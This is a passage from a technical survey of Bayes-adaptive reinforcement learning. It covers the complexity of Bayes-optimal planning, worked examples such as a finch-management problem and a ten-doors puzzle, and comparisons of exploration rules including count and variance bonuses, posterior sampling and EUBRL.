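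- Tests are free, and announcing a fault before step $N$ costs something. At step $N$, a correct announcement of fault $i$ earns $u_i$ and a wrong one incurs a penalty.

The agent's belief about the model corresponds to the mechanic's belief about the fault. If guessing the fault never increases the expected return, a policy worth at least $G$ exists if and only if a suitable plan of tests exists.

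Chadès and colleagues set the penalty to the largest $u_i$, which is not quite enough. Suppose there are two faults, each worth 1, and time for one test. The test always reads "normal" for fault A, and for fault B it reads "normal" or "high" with equal probability. Only "high" identifies the fault, so the test is worth 1/4 to the mechanic. But after "normal", fault A has probability 2/3, so an agent gains 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average by announcing A. This raises the value of the decision problem to 1/2. A penalty of 2, together with a free option to announce nothing, makes the two values equal again. In general the penalty may have to grow exponentially with $N$, but the number of digits needed to write it down grows only in proportion to $N$, so the translation is still fast and the theorem still holds.

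Finite-horizon POMDPs are also PSPACE-complete. Bayesian reinforcement learning therefore has the same worst-case complexity class, even though the agent can see the physical state and the hidden model never changes.

### Four experts and a finch

Chadès and colleagues applied the model to the Gouldian finch, a threatened bird of northern Australia. The physical state is whether the local population has a low or a high chance of persisting. Each year the managers can do nothing, improve fire and grazing management, control feral cats, or put up nesting boxes. Four experts each supplied a set of transition probabilities, and the prior gives each set the same weight.

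When the list of candidates is finite, a standard method solves the problem for every belief at once. A plan specifies a first action and a response to everything that might follow. It has an expected return under each candidate, and its value at a given belief is the average of these returns, weighted by the belief. The solver stores each plan as a vector of returns and keeps only plans that are best for at least one belief. With four actions and two visible states, there are about $4.6\times10^{18}$ plans for five steps, and the solver kept 3,753 vectors. The computation took 349 seconds, and beyond five steps the program ran out of memory (3.45 gigabytes). A version that used the fact that the state is visible took 107 seconds for the same five steps.

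Exact planning may take less computation than these figures suggest if a manager already knows the starting belief, because the 349 seconds were spent computing a policy for every possible prior. Each year has 4 × 2 = 8 possible results, so five years have 32,768 histories from a given start, which a computer can search in well under a second. Ten years lead to at most 3.3 million hyperstates.

Approximate solvers, which update values only at a sample of beliefs that the agent might reach, got much further. After half an hour on the infinite-horizon problem, the best one had reduced the difference between successive value estimates to 0.055, with rewards ranging from −5 to 20. In a second version with 81 physical states but only two experts, the same solver reduced this difference to below 0.001 in 19 seconds. The two versions differ in other ways, but the result suggests that extra candidates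 can slow a solver more than extra physical states.

In simulations, the policy did not always identify the correct expert. Experts 1 and 4 gave similar probabilities, and both favoured managing fire and grazing. When one of them was correct, the policy took the best action but could not easily distinguish between the two. When expert 3 was correct, the belief first moved towards expert 2, because both experts expected cat control to work well, and the belief took several years to recover.

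### Guarding against the worst candidate

Several 2026 papers on "multi-environment" problems study finite lists of candidate models. Most of their results concern a policy's return under the worst candidate rather than its average return under a prior, so they do not apply directly to Bayes-optimal planning.

A Bayes-optimal agent never needs to randomise, but an agent that guards against the worst case may have to. For example, a prize is behind one of two doors, and the agent may open one. If the prior gives the left door probability $b$, the best choice wins with probability $\max(b,1-b)$. In the worst case, opening a fixed door never wins, because the prize is behind the other, while choosing by coin toss wins half the time wherever the prize is.

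One half is also the lowest value that $\max(b,1-b)$ can take. Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, prove that the worst-case value equals the lowest Bayesian value over all priors for goals that depend on which states an endless run visits infinitely often. For finite-horizon rewards, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, derive the same equality from the min-max theorem of game theory.

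In terms of complexity class, worst-case planning is no harder than Bayesian planning. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, prove that worst-case planning is PSPACE-complete even if the physical state is also hidden. The key step in the proof is showing that with $n$ candidates, a random choice among at most $n$ deterministic policies is enough. Their solver is faster than the previous one, but the horizon remains the main obstacle. On a robot navigation problem with 48 states and two candidates, planning two steps ahead took 0.02 seconds and planning six steps ahead took 914 seconds. The longest horizon they solved on any problem was seven steps.

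Bovy and colleagues also help explain why a list of easy MDPs makes a hard problem. Suppose we draw one model at random from a class and do not tell the agent which. For some classes, the resulting problem is also a member of the class. This is true of models in which the agent observes nothing and of POMDPs in which only the starting state is random, and for both of these the worst-case problem stays in NP. It is not true of ordinary MDPs, because a hidden draw from a list of MDPs is a BAMDP, in which the agent sees the state but not the model.

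Deterministic candidates are also a useful special case for Bayesian planning. If each candidate allows only one next state for each state and action, every observation either fits a candidate or eliminates it. A plan for $M$ candidates then branches into at most $M$ histories, however long the horizon. It is therefore short enough to write down and check, though finding the best plan may still be hard.

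Over an infinite horizon, a fixed hidden model does make the problem easier. No algorithm can solve every infinite-horizon POMDP, but Bordais and Raskin show how to approximate the Bayesian value to any precision for the goals they study. Their method needs only polynomial memory if the probabilities are written in unary (as tally marks), which makes the input long when probabilities are finely graded. It works because uncertainty about a fixed model cannot grow on average, though a surprising observation can increase it. In their card game, the player starts out assigning probability 3/4 to one of two decks, and a single draw either raises this to 6/7 or lowers it to 3/5.

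Shifting a weight of $\varepsilon$ from one candidate to another provably changes the probability of success by at most $\varepsilon$. By the same argument, it changes the expected return by at most $\varepsilon$ times the range of possible returns. A planner can therefore drop a candidate once its weight is small enough, with a known limit on the resulting loss.

### Problems with a single state

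The best-known BAMDPs with a fast exact solution have only one physical state, so the hyperstate consists of the belief alone. These are *multi-armed bandits*, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between several actions, or arms, each with its own unknown distribution of rewards. The online shop of Ghavamzadeh and colleagues is a bandit if every customer sees one advertisement and then leaves.

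Even so, a single table for all the arms would be far too large. Ten arms with rewards of 1 or 0 require 20 counts, one for each reward on each arm, and up to 100 plays can produce $2.9\times10^{22}$ combinations of these counts. One arm alone has only 5,151 combinations.

Gittins found that with discounted rewards and an infinite horizon, one can analyse each arm separately. An arm with a given belief has a number, its *Gittins index*, and the optimal policy always plays the arm with the highest index. Duff and Barto define the index as the highest reward per unit of discounted time that the agent can get from the arm if it is free to choose when to stop:

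$$\nu=\max_{\tau}\frac{\mathbb E\big[\sum_{t<\tau}\gamma^t r_t\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\sum_{t<\tau}\gamma^t\big]},$$

where $\tau$ is the time at which the agent stops, after at least one play.

Suppose an arm pays 1 with unknown probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the prior is flat, and $\gamma=0.8$. Playing once and stopping gives a ratio of 0.5. Playing until the first loss gives a higher ratio. The chance of $t$ wins in a row is $1/(t+1)$, so the numerator is $\sum_t 0.8^t/(t+2)=1.265$, the denominator is $\sum_t 0.8^t/(t+1)=2.012$, and the ratio is 0.629. The index is at least that high, so an agent should prefer this arm to a certain 0.62 per step, even though the arm's expected payoff on the next play is only 0.5.

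The method works because an arm does not change while the agent is not playing it. In an MDP with several states, an action also moves the agent to a different state, where it faces different choices. Duff and Barto propose treating each action in the current state as an arm whose play lasts until the agent returns to that state. This is an approximation, and they had not yet tested it in experiments.

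### Identifying the model early

If an agent has a finite list of candidate models, it needs to plan over beliefs only until it has identified the true one. In *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, Arumugam and Singh define the *information horizon*, $\mathcal I$, as the first step by which the agent is certain of the model, whatever policy it follows and whatever it observes.

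They assume that rounding has already made the number of hyperstates, $|\mathcal X|$, finite. With $|\Theta|$ candidates, $|S|$ physical states, $|A|$ actions and horizon $H$, working backwards from the last step takes time of order

$$|\mathcal X|\,|A|\,|S|\,|\Theta|\,H .$$

Their algorithm first solves each candidate as an ordinary MDP and then works backwards over hyperstates from step $\mathcal I$, which takes

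$$|\Theta|\,|S|\,|A|\,\big(|\mathcal X|\,\mathcal I+|S|(H-\mathcal I)\big).$$

With a million hyperstates, 100 physical states, a horizon of 1,000 and an information horizon of 10, this reduces the computation by a factor of 99.

But the definition is very strict. Certainty requires observations that are impossible under every other candidate. The robot on the dry, wet or icy floor never makes such an observation, because it can slip on all three, so its information horizon is infinite. The horizon is also infinite if there is any policy under which the agent doesn't learn, such as Sam's relaxing every weekend. Arumugam and Singh acknowledge that considering all policies may be too strict and suggest using smaller classes of policies. They also point out that their algorithms need the information horizon as an input, which a designer will seldom know. Certainty is also not always necessary,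 since the finch managers could choose the right action without telling experts 1 and 4 apart.

*Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (2024) studies candidates that are easy to distinguish, where near-certainty about which one is true is enough. Suppose the predictions of any two of $L$ candidates differ by at least $d$ at every step. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, the number of steps that matters is about $\log(L/\varepsilon)/d^2$, and planning time grows like the number of actions raised to that power. If the exponential time hypothesis holds (a conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time), no algorithm can do much better in general. With four candidates, four actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and leaving out constants, there are about 550 action sequences when $d=0.9$ and about $5\times10^{24}$ when $d=0.3$.

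Another way to save computation is to merge similar beliefs. Arumugam and Singh choose a finite set of beliefs such that every possible belief is within a distance $\delta$ of one in the set, where distance is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one belief into the other. The set must include the beliefs that are certain of one candidate model. The planner then treats each belief as the nearest one in the set. Beliefs close to certainty become certain, which can make an infinite information horizon finite. If $\delta$ is too large, however, the agent becomes certain too soon, perhaps of the wrong model.

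For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the resulting policy loses at most

$$4\delta(H-h)(H-h+1)^2$$

from step $h$ onwards. At the first step of a ten-step problem this is $4\delta\times9\times100=3600\,\delta$. Since the total return cannot exceed 10, the bound says nothing unless $\delta$ is below about 0.003.

With two candidates, about 180 evenly spaced beliefs are enough to reach that threshold. With four candidates, a regular grid needs about 8 million, and guaranteeing a loss of no more than 1 takes nearly 8 billion. The time bound for planning with merged beliefs includes the square of the number of beliefs. A problem the size of the finch's, with two states and four actions, has at most 3.3 million hyperstates after ten steps from a known prior, so solving it exactly takes less computation than compressing it with this guarantee. The actual loss may be far smaller than the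 bound, but the paper is purely theoretical and does not measure it.

### Value functions as polynomials

With Dirichlet priors there is no finite list of candidates, so a plan's returns no longer fit into a vector with one entry per candidate. Poupart and colleagues proved that they fit into a polynomial instead. The earlier three-step choice between a safe reward of 0.55 and a risky one shows why. For a known $p$, choosing risky until the first loss and safe after that has an expected return of

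$$1.1+0.45p+0.45p^2+p^3 .$$

We find the plan's value under any belief by replacing each power of $p$ with its average under that belief. The averages are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 under the flat prior and 1/2, 3/8 and 5/16 under Beta(½,½), so the same polynomial gives the earlier values, 1.725 and 1.806. The best value at a belief is the highest average of any plan's polynomial under that belief.

The polynomials get longer as the planner looks further ahead. To add a step at the start of a plan, the planner multiplies the polynomial for each possible next state by the unknown probability of reaching that state, then adds the results. This can multiply the number of terms by the number of states. For five states and 20 steps, the planner may generate up to $5^{20}$ terms, or about $10^{14}$, before combining those with the same powers.

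Poupart and colleagues' BEETLE algorithm therefore approximates each new polynomial as closely as it can with a fixed set of 200 building blocks, and improves the policy only at 2,000 beliefs sampled in advance. They tested it on the chain and on a system that prompts people with cognitive disabilities through washing their hands, where the unknown is how a particular user will respond. The returns below are totals over 1,000 steps.

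| Problem | Unknowns | Informed optimum | Planning with the average model | BEETLE | BEETLE's planning time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 3677 | 3642 | 3650 | 1.9 |
| Chain | 2 | 3677 | 3257 | 3648 | 2.6 |
| Chain | 40 | 3677 | 3078 | 1754 | 32.8 |
| Hand-washing | 4 | 1153 | 1133 | 1146 | 14.4 |
| Hand-washing | 8 | 1153 | 991 | 1082 | 55.7 |
| Hand-washing | 270 | 1083 | 297 | 385 | 133.6 |

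The chain has the same five states in all three rows. BEETLE comes close to the informed optimum when there are one or two unknowns, but with 40 it does much worse than a rule that ignores the value of information.

A stronger prior can help. Poupart and colleagues strengthened the prior for the 40-unknown chain by adding imaginary observations in the proportions of the true model. The return rose to 3453 with 10 observations per row of the table and to 3656 with 30, but was only 2034 with 20. This dip, which they do not explain, suggests that the approximation is unstable. These priors also assume that the designer already roughly knows the true dynamics.

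### The worst case and the case at hand

PSPACE-completeness concerns the hardest problems of each size as the size grows, so it does not imply that any particular problem takes a lot of computation to solve. In the reduction, the difficulty comes from tests whose usefulness depends on the whole sequence of earlier readings, and many practical problems lack this dependence.

*Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discrete Uncertainty Domains* (Brunskill, 2012) gives an example with 3,840 candidate arrangements of a monster and pits. In this version of the Wumpus world, an agent on a grid tries to kill the monster without falling into a pit or being killed. Brunskill used a freely available POMDP solver with its precision set to 0.001, and the resulting policy had an average return of 0.656. A method that adds a reward for visiting uncertain parts of the world scored 0.478 after tuning.

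The computation an exact solution needs depends on how many hyperstates the agent can reach from its actual prior within the actual horizon. Here, the agent starts from one known belief and each observation can eliminate many arrangements at once, so it can reach only a tiny fraction of all possible beliefs. A grid over all beliefs would have been infeasible, since even with every weight restricted to a multiple of 0.1, it would contain about $2\times10^{29}$ beliefs over the 3,840 candidates. When there are too many reachable hyperstates for an exact solution, a planner can still search part of the tree from the agent's current hyperstate.

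## Cheap rules that plan with one model at a time

The least computationally demanding way to handle a Bayes-adaptive MDP is to plan as if the belief will not change. The agent still updates its belief after every observation, but whenever it plans, it picks a single transition table, treats it as correct and solves the resulting MDP. For the chain with 40 unknowns, each plan then involves five states instead of up to $10^{17}$ hyperstates. Planning this way assigns no value to gaining information, so the agent needs some other reason to explore.

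### Planning with the average model

The simplest rule supplies no such reason. It puts the averaged transition probabilities $\bar P(s'\mid s,b,a)$ into the Bellman equation and leaves the belief $b$ the same on both sides:

$$V_b(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar P(s'\mid s,b,a)\,V_b(s')\Big].$$

The agent takes the best action, updates $b$ and solves the equation again. This is the rule that kept Sam at home for good. It fails in the same way on Loop, a standard test in which two circuits of five steps share a starting point. One circuit gives a reward of 1 per lap and the other gives 2, but a single wrong action in the better circuit sends the agent back to the start. An agent can collect at most 400 in 1,000 steps. In Ma and Lee's tests (*EUBRL*, 2025), planning with the average model collected 233, not much more than the 200 available from the worse circuit.

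The same rule came close to the informed optimum on the chain with one unknown slip probability, because every action there gives the agent evidence about that probability, whether or not it is trying to learn.

### A bonus for rarely tried actions

Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, keep the average model but add a reward for actions the agent has seldom tried. Their bonus for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

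$$\frac{\beta}{1+n(s,a)},$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the total of the Dirichlet counts for that pair, including those from the prior, and $\beta$ is a number the designer chooses.

For Sam, only partying while healthy has unknown effects, so only that action needs a bonus. The flat prior has a total count of 2, which makes the bonus $\beta/3$ and raises the apparent value of partying from 30 to $30+\beta$. Relaxing is worth 32.81, so Sam goes to the first party if $\beta$ is above 2.81. With $\beta=3$, if the party leads to illness, the apparent value of partying drops to 28.5 and Sam gives it up. If it does no harm, the value rises to 37.2 and Sam goes again. These choices are sensible, and each takes no more computation than solving the original two-state problem. With $\beta=50$, though, Sam would need about 17 parties to give up partying if it led to illness seven times in ten.

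Kolter and Ng proved that the rule is nearly Bayes-optimal most of the time. They assume known rewards between 0 and 1, an independent Dirichlet prior for each state-action pair and an agent that always looks $H$ steps ahead. With $\beta=2H^2$, and with updates to a pair's counts stopping once the total passes $4H^3/\varepsilon$, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The agent's expected return over the next $H$ steps is within $\varepsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal return from the same hyperstate, on all but

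$$O\!\left(\frac{|S||A|H^6}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{|S||A|}{\delta}\right)$$

steps.

The proof starts from the fact that adding one to a Dirichlet count changes the predicted probabilities in that row by at most $2/(1+n)$ in total. This limits how much extra return the Bayes-optimal policy could gain by learning, and a bonus of $2H^2/(1+n)$ is large enough to cover that gain. The agent's estimate is therefore never below the true Bayesian value. If the estimate is much too high, the agent must be heading for state-action pairs it has rarely tried, and it can do that only a limited number of times before it has tried them all often enough.

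The guarantee is weak for problems of practical size. For five states, two actions, $H=6$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives about 2.5 million exceptional steps, not counting the unspecified constant. The guarantee also compares the agent with the Bayes-optimal policy from the point the agent has reached, so it doesn't count reward lost before then. In their test on the chain, Kolter and Ng got the best results with $\beta=2.5$, whereas the theorem requires $\beta=72$.

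### A bonus that uses the prior

A count records how often the agent has tried an action but not what it has learned from trying others. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012), in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, replace the count with the spread of the belief. When the rewards are known, their bonus is

$$\beta\sqrt{\sum_{s'}\operatorname{Var}_b\big[P(s'\mid s,a)\big]},$$

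where the variance is over the models the agent still considers possible. It measures only epistemic uncertainty, so it shrinks to zero with enough data.

With independent Dirichlet priors, this bonus is at most $\beta/\sqrt{n+1}$ and offers little beyond a bonus based only on counts. But if the agent knows that its world is deterministic, trying an action once reduces that action's bonus to zero. If the prior links different parts of the world, an observation in one place can also remove the bonus in another.

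Sorg and colleagues use a harder comparator than Kolter and Ng do, the optimal policy for the *true* model. They prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is close to this one on all but a limited number of steps, and that number depends on how quickly the variances shrink under the prior. The proof again needs a huge bonus, with $\beta$ at about 6,000 for a problem the size of the chain with $\gamma=0.95$ and $\delta=0.05$.

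They tested the rule on a version of the Wumpus world in which the agent has one arrow and only indirect signs of where the dangers are. Each rule had the same correct prior, and they tuned each coefficient separately.

| Rule | Average return per game |
|---|---|
| Variance bonus ($\beta=0.24$) | 0.508 |
| Bonus proportional to $1/n$ | 0.293 |
| Bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ | 0.291 |
| Average model, no bonus | 0.266 |
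| BOSS (several sampled models at once) | 0.183 |

An agent with a large count bonus spent most of its time on safe, uninformative actions, such as turning in circles, because it had not tried them often. BOSS samples several models and lets the planner choose which one holds in each state. Its agent shot its only arrow on the first move because the planner had chosen a model in which the monster stood in front of it. The agent with the variance bonus sometimes kept locating pits even after it knew where the monster was.

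### Posterior sampling

Instead of averaging the models, an agent can draw one at random from its belief and act as if it were true. Strens proposed this for reinforcement learning in 2000, based on an idea for simpler problems from 1933. In his version, as *Learning is planning* (2012) describes it, the agent keeps a sampled model for a set number of steps and then draws another. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, studied tasks that restart every $H$ steps. At the start of each such episode, the agent

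1. draws one MDP from its current belief,
2. computes the optimal policy for that MDP,
3. follows that policy to the end of the episode and updates the belief.

The rule has no bonus and no coefficient to tune. From the flat prior, Sam draws $p$ above 0.607 about 39% of the time, and then parties. If Sam draws a lower value and relaxes, the belief stays the same, so the next draw has the same chance of leading Sam to party. As long as the belief leaves some probability that partying is better, Sam will eventually try it.

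Osband and colleagues proved the first regret bound for this method, measuring regret against the informed optimum and averaging over the prior as well as chance events. Given everything the agent has seen, the true model and the sampled one have the same distribution, so the best achievable return is on average the same in both. The expected regret of an episode is therefore the policy's expected return in the sampled model minus its expected return in the true one. If these differ, the sampled model was wrong about states that the agent is now visiting, and those visits correct its belief, so the agent can't keep incurring large regret without learning.

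For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, an earlier bound on the total regret of posterior sampling grows like $S\sqrt{AH^3K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, reduced the factor $S$ to $\sqrt S$, but only for independent Dirichlet priors.

They also explained why sampling tends to beat "optimistic" methods, which plan with the most favourable model that the data allow. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to one of 1,000 others, half of which give a reward of 1. The average reward over a few hundred visits gives a good estimate of the first state's value. An optimistic method that puts a separate margin of error on each of the 1,000 probabilities can raise the probabilities of all the rewarding states together, which makes its estimate far too high. A model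 drawn at random from the belief is very unlikely to err in the same direction on all of these probabilities.

The best current bound is from September 2026. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that unmodified posterior sampling has regret of at most

$$C\sqrt{SAH^3K\,\beta_KL_K}+C\,S^2AH^2\,\beta_KL_K$$

under *any* prior, however it links the parts of the model. Here $C$ is a constant and $\beta_K$ and $L_K$ are logarithmic factors. The dynamics may differ from one step of the episode to the next, and for such problems no method can guarantee slower growth in $K$ for every prior.

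The planner computes the values of the next states from the same sampled table that contains the errors, so errors in the table and errors in the values may reinforce each other. To handle this, earlier proofs that allowed any prior bounded the error for every possible set of values, which added a factor of $\sqrt S$. Goo and Hong compare both the sampled and the true table with the observed frequencies. Most of the error then pairs each table with its own values and is easy to bound. The rest depends on the difference between the two sets of values, which they show is small when the regret is small. The extra dependence on $S$ remains only in the second term, which hardly grows with $K$.

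That second term dominates for a long time. With five states, two actions, ten-step episodes and the unnamed constants set to 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret of $10K$ until about 370,000 episodes. The theorem also assumes exact sampling and exact planning, and sampling from the belief can be difficult when the prior is complicated. For models with known rewards whose transition probabilities depend linearly on $d$ unknown numbers at each step, Goo and Hong's bound grows like $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ and does not depend on the number of states.

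These bounds are averages over the prior, so regret can still be high in particular environments. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) lists modified versions, including OPSRL and Bayes-UCBVI, that add optimism to guarantee performance in the worst environment too.

### Ten doors and a lever

Osband and colleagues note that posterior sampling is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of the Bayes-optimal policy. A small example shows how much posterior sampling can differ from that policy. An agent has 20 steps in which it can open any of ten doors or pull a lever. One door, equally likely to be any of the ten, gives a reward of 1 each time the agent opens it, and the others give nothing. Pulling the lever gives no reward but reveals the right door.

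The Bayes-optimal policy pulls the lever first and then opens the right door 19 times, for a return of 19. Opening one door at random before pulling the lever would give an expected return of $0.1\times20+0.9\times18=18.2$.

Posterior sampling never pulls the lever. Each sampled model specifies which door gives reward, so under that model pulling the lever would waste a step and reveal nothing new. The agent instead opens the door that the sampled model specifies, rules it out if it gives no reward, and samples again. It is equally likely to find the right door on each of tries 1 to 10. If it succeeds on try $k$, it earns $21-k$, so its average return is 15.5.

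| Rule | Average return |
|---|---|
| Informed optimum | 20 |
| Bayes-optimal policy | 19 |
| Variance bonus, $\beta$ above 0.19 | 19 |
| Average model | 15.5 |
| Count bonus, $\beta$ below 1 | 15.5 |
| Posterior sampling, new draw at every step | 15.5 |
| Posterior sampling, new draw every five steps | 5 |

A count bonus doesn't help because an untried door gets the same bonus as the untried lever and also has a chance of paying. The variance bonus helps because it is larger for the lever. If we treat "paid" and "did not pay" as two possible next states, the bonus is $0.42\beta$ for a door and $0.95\beta$ for the lever, whose ten possible readings are all uncertain. The lever's bonus is greater than the door's bonus plus its expected payment of 0.1 once $\beta$ exceeds 0.19.

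But the variance bonus would also favour a useless lever. Suppose a second lever reveals which of a thousand lamps is broken. Its bonus is about $1.00\beta$, so the agent pulls it first and earns 18. A Bayes-optimal agent would ignore this lever, because knowing which lamp is broken could not change what it does next.

Posterior sampling's regret here is 4.5, compared with 1 for the Bayes-optimal policy. With 100 doors, it would be 49.5, while the Bayes-optimal policy's would still be 1. Neither policy's regret grows once the agent has found the door, so over a million steps both look negligible. Regret bounds describe how regret grows over many episodes and for the hardest priors. We can't tell from them whether an agent has missed an easy way to get information in a simple problem.

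Posterior sampling can also explore too much, because it ignores how many chances remain to use what the agent learns. In the earlier three-step choice between a safe reward of 0.55 and a risky action with a flat prior, an agent that draws a new model at every step earns 1.634 on average, slightly less than the 1.650 from always choosing the safe reward. On the last step, an agent that still has the flat belief takes the risky action 45% of the time, although that action's average reward is lower and the agent can no longer use the result.

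### Finding the best policy or earning the most

Kolter and Ng proved that a rule with their kind of bonus can't be relied on both to be nearly Bayes-optimal and to find the best policy in the end. If a bonus never exceeds $\beta/n^p$ for some fixed $\beta$ and some $p>\tfrac12$, there is an environment in which, with probability above 0.15, the agent's policy is worse than the best one by a fixed amount for an unlimited number of steps.

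Their counterexample has two actions. The first gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, which the agent doesn't know. The second gives a known reward slightly below 0.75, which can be 0.731 when the bonus is $\beta/n$ with $\beta=2.5$. After 134 tries of the first action, if its average reward is one standard deviation below 0.75, the estimate plus the bonus falls under 0.731 and the agent switches to the second action. It learns nothing new there, so it never switches back, and it loses an average of 0.019 per step from then on. A bonus of $\beta/\sqrt n$ would still be 0.22 at that point, so the agent would keep trying the first action.

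The Bayes-optimal policy can get stuck too. In the choice between the safe 0.55 and the risky action, an agent that always looks three steps ahead switches to the safe action after a single failure and stays there. If $p$ is actually 0.9, this happens one time in ten, and the agent then loses 0.35 per step forever. Switching is the right decision under the agent's prior, because another try would give up more reward than the agent could expect to recover within three steps. An agent that looks further ahead has more to gain from another try, so it gives up later.

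According to Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, the bonus can decay as fast as $1/n$ because the aim is to match the Bayesian solution, while methods that aim for the true optimum typically use $1/\sqrt n$. The difference may be small in practice. On the chain with nothing known, Sorg and colleagues measured returns of 3430 and 3462 for the two bonuses, with standard errors of 20 to 50.

### Weighing the reward by what the agent knows

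Adding a bonus leaves the estimated reward at full weight even when it rests on one lucky result. EUBRL, which Ma and Lee published in December 2025, mixes the two quantities instead:

$$r_{\text{EUBRL}}=(1-P_U)\,\bar r+P_U\,\mathcal E,\qquad P_U=\frac{\mathcal E}{\mathcal E_{\max}}.$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward under the belief, $\mathcal E$ is the remaining uncertainty about the pair multiplied by a scaling factor $\eta$, and $\mathcal E_{\max}$ is the largest value of $\mathcal E$. The estimated reward counts for more as the uncertainty falls. If the estimated reward is 0.8, the uncertainty is 0.5 and its maximum is 1, EUBRL gives $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.5=0.65$, whereas an additive bonus would give 1.3. The agent then plans with the average model as before.

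For discounted problems with rewards of bounded size, Ma and Lee prove that regret over $T$ steps is at most of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{SAT}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}}+\frac{S^2A}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

ignoring logarithms. The comparator at each step is the informed optimum from the agent's current state. The first term matches the best possible rate, and it dominates once $T$ exceeds $S^3A/(1-\gamma)$, which is 5,000 steps for the chain with $\gamma=0.95$. They prove a similarly tight bound on the number of steps at which the policy is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than optimal. Both results hold with high probability in any such environment, and they extend to common priors, including independent Dirichlets for the transitions with normal distributions for the mean rewards.

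This is consistent with Kolter and Ng's result, even though $P_U$ and $\mathcal E$ each shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ and their product shrinks like $1/n$. Kolter and Ng fix the coefficient first and then construct an environment where it fails, whereas Ma and Lee choose $\eta$ after fixing the environment and the precision. With $\eta$ held at 1, they show that EUBRL can also get stuck forever on the worse of two actions if the prior is confidently wrong.

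Their results on the two small tests, over 1,000 steps with nothing known in advance, were as follows.

| Rule | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Average model | 3078 | 233 |
| Posterior sampling | 3158 | 377 |
| Kolter and Ng's bonus | 3430 | 386 |
| Variance bonus | 3465 | – |
| EUBRL | 3473 | 395 |
| Informed optimum | 3677 | 400 |

EUBRL's lead over the variance bonus on the chain is well within the standard errors. The harder tests separate the methods more clearly. In DeepSea, the agent crosses an $N\times N$ grid and finds a treasure only if it goes right at every step, with a small penalty each time. An agent that moves at random would succeed about once in a million attempts at $N=20$. Posterior sampling solved small grids but scaled badly, and Ma and Lee attribute this to drawing new models too often. In the version with random transitions and rewards, EUBRL with a more exploratory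 prior succeeded in every run.

LazyChain was designed to encourage an agent to do nothing. The agent starts in the middle of a line, and each move carries a penalty of 1. The reward at the left end exactly cancels the penalties for getting there, the reward at the right end exceeds them, and standing still has no penalty. EUBRL succeeded more often than the other methods and needed fewer steps, even when 20% of the moves went the wrong way. Each result on these larger tasks comes from 20 runs.

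### Measuring what there is to learn

When a robot's state consists of continuous measurements, the agent never visits the same state twice, so counts are of little use. Some methods give a bonus for *prediction error*, on the assumption that a surprising outcome means there is something to learn. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) analysed an alternative, the *expected information gain*, which is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the model.

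For Sam's first party, the information gain is 0.28 bits. After 1,000 parties, 700 of them harmless, it is about 0.0007 bits. A bonus for prediction error also counts aleatoric uncertainty, so with that bonus Sam would keep going to parties even with almost nothing left to learn from them.

Caron and colleagues proved that the information gain falls to zero as the belief settles on the true dynamics, provided the prior does not exclude them, so the bonus eventually stops distorting the agent's choices. How fast it falls depends on the smoothness $\alpha$ of the dynamics and the combined number of dimensions $D$ of the state and action. For one standard family of priors, the rate is $n^{-1/(2+D/\alpha)}$ after $n$ observations. With $\alpha=2$, halving the bonus takes 8 times as much data in two dimensions and 128 times as much in ten.

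Caron and colleagues tested the bonus on a car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, with random noise in its movement. The agent learned several neural-network models of the dynamics, used them to simulate trajectories for planning, and measured the information gain by how much the models disagreed. When the noise varied with position and speed, the agent solved the task within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 8 of 20 when the bonus was the total uncertainty of the prediction. With constant noise, the figures were 17 and 10. The same bonus did not help an agent that learned only from past rewards without planning, at least within 1,000 steps with constant noise. Caron and colleagues conclude that the extra computation is worthwhile when real experience is hard to collect, and that simpler bonuses may be enough when it is easy to collect.

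### Choosing a rule

If every action tests the same few unknowns, planning with the average model is probably enough, and it takes the least work. If the task restarts many times and the designer can draw samples from the belief, posterior sampling is a good default because it needs no tuning and has the strongest guarantee for arbitrary priors. The designer still has to decide how long the agent keeps each sample. An agent that keeps a wrong model for a long time loses a lot of reward, as with the doors, but one that changes models too often may never complete a plan that takes many steps.

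A bonus suits a single long run, or a task in which the agent gets only one life. With independent Dirichlet priors, a bonus based on counts works about as well as one based on variance and is simpler to compute. With a prior that links different parts of the world, using the variance or the information gain is worth the extra computation, as the Wumpus results show. The coefficients in the proofs are far too large to use. A designer who trusts the prior can instead draw a few hundred environments from it, run the agent in each with several values of $\beta$, and keep the best value. The designer can also use these simulations to compare the bonus with posterior sampling.

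None of these rules is reliable when the horizon is short and an action's only value is the information it provides. A bonus may happen to favour such an action, but only a planner that accounts for how the belief changes within the plan can calculate whether the information justifies using a step to get it.

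## Searching ahead from the current belief

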